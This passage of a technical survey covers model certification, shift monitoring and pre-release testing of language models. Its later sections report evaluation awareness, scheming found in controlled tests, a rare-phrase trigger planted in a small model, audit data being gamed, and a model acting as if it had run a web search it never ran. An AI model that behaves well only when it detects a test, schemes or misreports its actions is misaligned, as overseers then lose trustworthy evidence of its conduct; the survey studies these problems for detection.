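If 10% of cases are unreliable, the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, and α is 10%, the guarantee is only 68%. The version that corrects probabilities guarantees only the overall average.

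### Certifying a model on its own training data

The methods so far use labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on, which is a major drawback when labels are scarce. PAC-Bayes bounds let a developer train and certify a model on the same cases, but they include a penalty that grows with the complexity of what the model learned. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies these bounds to judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answers are safe.

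They take an existing judge and train a small set of adjustments for a new safety policy. The penalty depends on L, the number of bits it takes to write down the adjustments. If the adjusted judge makes no errors on the n training cases, then with 95% confidence

true error ≤ 1 − exp( −( L ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05) ) / n )

The most compact adjustments to Llama Guard 3 8B, a judge with 8 billion parameters, take 80 bits, or 91 with the overhead of the code. With the smallest dataset, of 792 cases, the limit on the error rate is 8.4%. The 3/n rule would give 0.4%, but only for a judge trained on other data. On a dataset of about 300,000 cases, ordinary fine-tuning produced adjustments of 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and the limit was 100%. Compact adjustments lowered the limit to between 17% and 23%, depending on the judge, but the judges' error rates on test data were 2 to 7 percentage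 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The certificate limits the judge's average error on answers from one fixed source. It no longer applies if the developer updates the judged model, rewrites its system prompt or changes how it picks words, or if users start to ask different questions. Lamb and colleagues leave such changes outside the scope of their work. The proof also requires the original judge to be independent of the certification cases, which is hard to confirm when those cases come from public benchmarks.

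### Certificates after a shift

Priye and colleagues measured how shift affects a certificate. Their gate routed customers' requests to services and had to be right 90% of the time. They created label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the services, and concept shift by turning some of the model's confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the requests.

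| Change | Response | Right, among answered requests | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old gate | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the exact shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% concept shift | Recalibrate with fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% concept shift | Recalibrate with fresh labels | no certificate | none |

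Reweighting repaired the label shift when the new share of out-of-scope requests was known exactly, but the gate then refused more than half of all requests. When the share was estimated, the gate missed its target. Reweighting can't help with concept shift, because the inputs are as common as before and every weight is 1. Fresh labels helped with the smaller concept shift. With the larger one, a tenth of the confident answers that had been right were now wrong, so even a previously perfect model would use up its whole error allowance.

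A developer could instead certify a model in advance for every environment within some distance of the original. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance ρ, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the old error rate is e, then in any environment within distance ρ

new error ≤ e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

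as long as ρ isn't too large. The formula treats the model as a black box, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to large image classifiers.

The bound can be close to the true error, as in the example of the hospital with the harmless infection. Before the infection, treating everyone with the sign as ill was wrong for 10% of patients. The distance between the old and new environments is 0.173. The bound on the new error is 28.8%, and the true new error is 28%.

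The distance covers inputs and outcomes together, so the hospital needs diagnoses to measure it. Using only the scans, the hospital would find that the share of patients with the sign had risen from 18% to 36%, a distance of 0.145. The bound would then be 25.3%, which is less than the true error. Weber and colleagues' certificate depends on a ρ that someone has to supply, and unlabelled data can provide only a lower bound on ρ.

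### Betting against a model

A certificate describes the environment at the time of sampling. To find out when it stops being true, the clinic has to keep testing, but repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If the clinic ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week on new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 93%.

Tests by betting avoid this problem. Say that a gambler doubts the hospital model's 50% for patients with the sign. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each diagnosis, bets half of it at the model's own odds that the patient is healthy. At even odds, the gambler's wealth grows by half if the patient is healthy and falls by half if the patient is ill. A typical run at the screening clinic might go as follows:

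| Patient with the sign | Diagnosis | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | 1.50 |
| 2 | healthy | 2.25 |
| 3 | healthy | 3.38 |
| 4 | ill | 1.69 |
| 5 | healthy | 2.53 |
| 6 | healthy | 3.80 |
| 7 | healthy | 5.70 |
| 8 | healthy | 8.54 |
| 9 | healthy | 12.8 |
| 10 | healthy | 19.2 |
| 11 | healthy | 28.8 |

If the model were right, each bet would be fair and the gambler's average wealth would stay at 1 unit. The chance of ever reaching 20 units would then be at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality), because a gambler who stopped at 20 would otherwise average more than 1 unit. The clinic can therefore check the wealth after every patient and raise an alarm at 20 units, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In the table, the alarm comes at patient 11.

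The delay is shorter when the model is more wrong. If the true rate is 8.3%, an alarm takes about ten patients with the sign. If the true rate is 45%, it takes about 600, even for a gambler who bets the ideal amount, a tenth of the current wealth. A gambler who kept betting half would usually lose almost everything. When the gap between the true rate and the model's rate is small, halving it roughly quadruples the wait.

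Priye and colleagues found such delays with a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of requests and split its false-alarm allowance across two signals and 40 checkpoints. They report that it caught only 11.3% of a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes, which appears to mean that the alarm went off in 11.3% of simulated runs. By the time such a monitor raises an alarm, the model has already answered many requests wrongly.

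### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales extend the betting idea to models that don't state probabilities. The tester compares each new case's conformal score with earlier ones and computes its p-value, the share of scores at least as large, with ties broken at random. If all cases are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's wealth by

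1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε = −1, 0 or 1

Setting ε = −1 bets that cases will be unusually strange. A case with p = 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one with p = 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. The factor averages 1 over all values of p, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Suppose that p-values fall only between 0 and 0.5 after a change. A gambler who starts betting when the change happens reaches 20 units after about 14 cases. A gambler who has already made the same bet on 100 unchanged cases will typically have about 0.01 units left and need about 35 cases to reach 20. Prinster and colleagues therefore use a strategy that keeps moving money among the three values of ε.

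Like a one-off two-sample test, these alarms don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. When family doctors start referring patients because of the shadow, the model's 50% stays right, but its scores get worse because more patients are hard to diagnose, and the alarm goes off.

WATCH corrects for this by importance-weighting the earlier cases when it computes the p-value. In the referral example, the weighted scores match the new ones, so no alarm is needed. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm goes off but the second martingale shows no change, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a concept shift, such as one caused by a new microbe that makes sepsis more severe in children. If both show a change, they diagnose a shift in the inputs too extreme for reweighting, such as patients much older than any in the training data.

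The false-alarm guarantee now covers gradual changes in the inputs, but only if the estimated weights are right. Prinster and colleagues also had to add an assumption missing from earlier versions of their theory, and they report that their experiments are unaffected. The diagnosis is less certain when several things change together. During the harmless infection, the sign becomes more common and its meaning changes, so both martingales could react in a way that suggests only the inputs have changed.

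### Raising an alarm only for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the harm directly. The user picks a loss with a fixed maximum, such as the error rate, and a tolerance. From labelled old cases, the method computes an upper limit on the old loss. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower limit on the new loss, which has to be valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when

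lower limit on new loss > upper limit on old loss + tolerance

If the average loss since the start never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses. This holds even if the environment keeps changing, provided the cases are independent.

For example, suppose the hospital had an error rate of 10% on 10,000 old patients and tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points, with δ = 5%. If the harmless infection raises the error rate to 28%, simple versions of these limits trigger an alarm after about 600 diagnoses. If it raises the rate to only 18%, the alarm takes about 47,000 diagnoses. Podkopaev and Ramdas use sharper limits, which would need fewer diagnoses. Prinster and colleagues argue that tracking the loss still tends to detect harm more slowly than their martingales.

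The delay is much longer if the harm starts late, because the earlier good results count towards the average. If the infection arrives after 10,000 trouble-free patients, detecting it with the same limits takes about 9,600 further diagnoses. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee is then that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. At δ = 5% that is only 20 cases, so a user would have to choose a far smaller δ and accept slower alarms.

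The choice of loss also determines what counts as harm. The error rate is 10% at both the hospital and the screening clinic, and the Brier score improves from 0.055 at the hospital to 0.028 at the clinic because most patients there are easy to classify. A monitor of either loss would never raise an alarm, while the gambler who bets against the model's 50% prediction needs about ten patients with the sign to detect that it is wrong.

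### Late, partial and missing labels

All these monitors except the martingale on inputs need outcomes. If the clinic sees 100 patients a week and diagnoses take three months, 1,300 patients pass before the first label arrives, and no outcome-based alarm can come sooner. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. But if biopsies confirm illness within a week and confirming health takes months of follow-up, the first labels will come almost entirely from ill patients. The gambler who bets on "healthy" would then lose money even if the model's 50% estimate of illness were far too high.

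Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels on only some cases, which works if those cases are a random sample. If the clinic confirms diagnoses only for patients with the sign, no monitor can detect a rise in missed illness among patients without it.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of labels with a second model that predicts outcomes. In the simplest form of this idea, the second model estimates the deployed model's loss on all cases, and the labelled cases are used to correct the bias in that estimate. For example, the second model might estimate that the deployed model has an error rate of 8% on 10,000 patients. If the actual error rate on 200 labelled patients is 4 percentage points higher than the second model estimated for them, the corrected estimate for all patients is 12%. A poor second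 model makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

That correction is impossible without labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a test that estimates the model's error on each case and raises an alarm when the share of cases with estimated error above a threshold rises significantly. The test aims to control the false-alarm rate over the whole period of use. Its alarms depend on the error estimates staying informative after the shift. Like any method without labels, it can't detect a change in what the sign means if the scans stay the same.

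### Adjusting instead of raising an alarm

Adaptive conformal inference responds to misses by changing the size of the prediction sets. After each outcome, it updates the level α_t that it uses in place of α when it sets the threshold:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises α_t by 0.001.

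*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proves that the long-run share of misses approaches α for every possible sequence of data, even without exchangeability. Below zero, α_t produces sets that contain every answer and can't miss, and above 1 it produces empty sets that always do. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases then shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most

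( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT)

With the numbers above and a starting level of 10%, this is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

Like Foster and Vohra's forecaster, the method can meet its guarantee without any ability to predict the answers. Sets that contain every possible answer nine times out of ten, and no answer the tenth time, meet a 10% miss target exactly. The guarantee also doesn't limit misses within a short period or a particular group of patients. The sets grow when the model gets worse, so a user who wants a warning has to watch their size.

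Late labels make the method overshoot. Suppose the share of misses jumps from 10% to 28%, and each outcome arrives 500 cases late. The first 500 sets after the change get no correction. Their outcomes then lower α_t by an average of 0.0018 each. After about 56 of them, α_t falls below zero and every set contains every answer. The rest of the 500 outcomes still lower it, to about −0.8. A step ten times smaller would lower α_t only to 0.01, but would make the method react ten times more slowly if labels were prompt. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this trade-off in data whose mean or variance changes, and selects a separate step size for each length of delay.

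## Models that pass the same tests and behave differently in use

Testing a model on labelled patients from the screening clinic supports a guarantee about its performance there, as long as future patients resemble those in the sample. Two models with identical results on the sample can still make very different predictions for patients unlike any in it. Developers of language models face this problem with every release, because they have to test a model before people use it.

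### Training runs with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. One of its simplest examples is an epidemic forecast with two parameters, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Infections first grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β or D individually. At a growth rate of 10% a day, β = 0.3 with D = 5 fits as well as β = 0.15 with D = 20, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 6% with the first pair and 30% with the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which training started.

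Neural networks have millions of such numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were about 11 points apart on the pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger model trained on far more images was 55.5% accurate on pixelated images, but its copies also varied more on those than on ordinary ones.

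Underspecification is different from a misleading pattern in the training data. If doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, every well-trained model will learn to rely on the ink and will fail on unmarked skin. An underspecified training procedure can produce either a good model or a bad one, and held-out data can't distinguish them.

Calibration can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics. Two had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A hospital with only the first four types could test both copies for years without noticing the difference. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its copies seemed to vary more on some skin types than on others, but chance could explain most of this.

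Later work has found both large and small effects of the seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to estimate how much more evidence researchers need to call one medical-imaging model better than another when results vary between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models from three seeds and compared their grammar on a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and gaps tended to be larger where accuracy was low. Three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, and the study did not test behaviour on unusual inputs.

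A developer can look for this problem by training several copies of a model and comparing their outputs on unusual inputs. If the outputs differ, the training data didn't determine how the model handles those inputs. Matching outputs can still all be wrong in the same way. A clinic that buys a single finished model can't make this comparison.

### Two models with identical test results

A tester could distinguish the two eye-disease models by using the fifth camera. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that no amount of data from the test environment can distinguish:

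1. Train a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of an outcome, on artificial data.
2. Include an extra input that is zero in every training and test case, and give it a weight of zero.
3. Copy the model and change the copy's weight on this input to 8.

In testing, the extra input adds 8 × 0 = 0 to the copy's log-odds, so both models give every case the same probability and have identical accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. But if the input becomes 1 in use, the copy's log-odds rise by 8, which raises a probability of 10% to 99.7%. In the experiment, the original model's accuracy in use was 82% and the copy's was 41%.

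For example, the extra input could record whether a patient had a portable scan. If the hospital has no portable scanner, nobody can tell from its records what either model would do with such a scan. Any test that uses only these records and the models' predictions on them flags the copy exactly as often as the original. Two models produce the same data here, just as three environments did in the earlier example of the clinic's scans. Labels don't help. The input doesn't have to be exactly constant. When Shakhovska and colleagues let it vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 during testing, the models' coverage still differed by less than half a percentage point.

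Anyone who can read the copy's weights will see the 8. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires access to its internal structure. That conclusion seems too strong, because their theorem covers only tests on data from the test environment. An auditor who can choose the inputs could set the portable-scan field to 1 and see the probability jump, without reading any weights. Finding the right input is much harder when there are many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion three-word phrases to try.

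Access to the weights may also not be enough. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data that paired a rare phrase with one of two labels. When they added the phrase to texts with the other label, the model misclassified almost all of them, compared with 39% for a model trained without the phrase. Conformal coverage on ordinary texts stayed between 88% and 90%, so it did not reveal the problem. The researchers also used the model's internals to measure how much each word influenced its answers, but only on ordinary texts, and these measurements did not reveal the phrase's effect either.

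They had more success with a simpler text classifier that they manipulated in the same way. As the manipulation got stronger, their measure of change in the model's reasons rose from 0.10 to 0.18. But their certificate allows values up to 0.20, so even the most strongly manipulated model would have passed this part.

Even perfectly readable weights show only what a model will predict. Whether a weight of 8 is wrong depends on how often patients with portable scans are ill. If doctors use the portable scanner only for patients too sick to move, the copy could be the better model. The hospital can't check this in its own records, because it has no such patients.

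### Passing an audit without the property

If a provider knows the audit data, its model can pass the audit and still behave differently in use, even when the environment hasn't changed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies cryptographic audits, in which a provider proves that a secret model reaches some target, such as 99% accuracy, on the auditor's data. The provider can also prove that customers later get the same model.

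Luck and colleagues show that a provider who sees the audit data in advance can prepare training data that produce a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh cases from the same distribution. The cryptography works as intended, but it only proves how the model performs on a fixed list of cases. Three of the nine published schemes they reviewed were vulnerable to this attack, and another three would be if the auditor used public data.

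The earlier guarantees from labelled samples assume that the test cases played no part in producing the model. If a seller has seen the clinic's 300 test patients, finding no missed illnesses among them puts no limit on the miss rate for other patients. Luck and colleagues propose that the provider commit to a model before seeing the test data, and that the auditor draw that data independently of the model and its training set. Reusing a test set is unsafe if the provider has learned much of its contents. These rules restore the guarantee for the distribution the auditor samples from, which may still differ from the one in deployment.

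### How post-training changes a language model's confidence

Language models first learn to predict the next word, usually with log loss, which rewards correct probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes these base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers then post-train them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that a program can check. This post-training tends to worsen calibration, even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) and *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describe this effect. However, the three papers rely partly on the same older studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

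The reward used in training can explain part of the effect. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Now suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, it earns

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

points on average. If it always chooses A, it earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

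*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an answer earns the same reward whether the model expresses 51% or 99% confidence in it. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a blind guess among four options gains a quarter of a point on average.

The damage can be avoided. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned one small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers, restored calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had damaged. Further reinforcement learning narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who looked only at the average gap would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

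Evidence is also mixed on whether users should rely on a model's stated confidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that for models trained on human preferences, stated confidence can be more reliable than output probabilities. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence often clusters on a few values, even after training meant to improve it.

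The paper adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. For one method, this raised the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy across datasets from 0.62 to 0.98 in mathematics, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 in general reasoning. Rank correlation measures only whether confidence is lower on harder datasets. A model that stated 99% confidence on easy datasets and 95% on hard ones would get a perfect score even if it answered half the hard questions wrong.

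Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. A calibration test in one format may therefore be wrong about the model's calibration in another.

### When a model can recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, can act like the extra input in Shakhovska and colleagues' construction. Nearly every test contains signs that it is a test, and real use mostly lacks them, so test results may not show how the model behaves without those signs.

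For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, a developer who runs 10,000 of them will see about two failures and can calculate a 95% upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate. If the model also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 1.9%, about 30 times that limit. The developer calculated the limit correctly, but from a sample of tests, so it doesn't apply to real use.

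*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model can tell tests from real use. The model reads 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answers up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seems to have a real need. Each transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The model's result is its AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

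Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best: 0.89 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Comparing the two benchmarks is risky because their transcripts and questions differ. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could lower scores by as much as 0.08. Scores also depended on which company's model had written the real-use transcripts.

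Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model notices without being asked. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to ask it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also found such a distinction, although nobody had trained the models to make it. The distinction might not affect behaviour, but according to Li and colleagues, several studies have changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal signal.

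A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a statement that the model may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. The absence of such statements is weak evidence that a model hasn't detected a test, because they almost never appear in the output of models that don't write out their reasoning.

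Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model stated too often that it was being tested.

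This makes improvements on such tests hard to interpret. In joint work with Apollo Research, an AI-safety organization, OpenAI found signs of scheming (pretending to share the developers' goals while secretly pursuing others) in controlled tests and developed a training method to reduce it (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). A lower rate of scheming in tests after this training could mean that the model behaves better, recognizes the tests more often, or both.

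How a model responds to signs that it is being tested also depends on an implicit prior, its assumption about how common tests are. In an OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but also 5.4% of real conversations. Such a classification multiplies the odds that a conversation is a test by about 18. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, a conversation classified as a test has only a 1.8% probability of being one. A model that had met tests half of the time in training would put the probability at 95%. In principle, the methods for recovering a language model's prior could estimate this one too.

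### Tests built from real conversations

The same study tries to make the test environment resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
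3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the known kinds.
4. After release, count them in the same way in real conversations and compare.

The table shows how often GPT-5.2 gave signs of evaluation awareness in real conversations and in two groups of alignment tests.

| Sign | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9% or more |
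| States in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Williams and colleagues then compared forecasts with outcomes for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations that had caused problems before, cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For that content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests were right 54% of the time.

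The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. It did so in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. The largest error was for the model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

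The same grading model counts misbehaviour before and after release, so any misbehaviour it can't recognize is missing from both counts. Simulations can also miss rare failures, because one million simulated conversations have less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made from recent private data. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to certify that a rate is below a strict limit.

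Old conversations also can't show how people will use a model with new abilities. Williams and colleagues keep the user's messages fixed and generate a single reply, so the simulation leaves out how users would react to the new model.

### Predictions that change the environment

In some environments, the outcome depends on the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to patients with a certain condition only if a model predicts at least a 50% chance of survival. These patients have a 70% survival rate with intensive care and a 20% survival rate without it.

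Of these patients, 70% survive with intensive care and 20% survive without it. They receive that care if the model predicts a 70% chance of survival but not if it predicts 20%, so either prediction is calibrated. Both models pass every calibration test on the hospital's own patients, but 50 more patients in every 100 die when the hospital uses the second. Betting against its 20% prediction gains nothing on average, so the monitor based on betting isn't expected to raise an alarm. More labels from the deployment environment don't help either, because the model's predictions helped to produce them.

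The hospital could discover the problem by giving intensive care to some patients regardless of the prediction. If 14 of 20 such patients survived, the 20% figure clearly wouldn't apply to patients who receive care, since the chance of at least 14 surviving at that rate is about 2 in a million. Records from before the model was introduced could also help, if doctors gave intensive care to similar patients then.

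Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. Suppose 40% of patients develop a complication without preventive treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the model reports a higher risk, so that each percentage point of reported risk lowers the actual rate by 0.6 points. A model trained on untreated patients reports 40%, and the rate falls to 16%. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it reports 16%, doctors treat less intensively, and the rate rises to 30.4%. With further retraining, the rate moves to 21.8%, then 26.9%, and eventually settles at 25%, where it matches the reported risk.

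If each point of reported risk lowered the rate by a full point, the model's prediction would alternate indefinitely between 40% and 0% with each retraining, and each version would be wrong as soon as doctors used it. Even the stable 25% is correct only while doctors keep responding in the same way. If they stopped the preventive treatment because 25% seemed acceptable, the rate would return to 40%.
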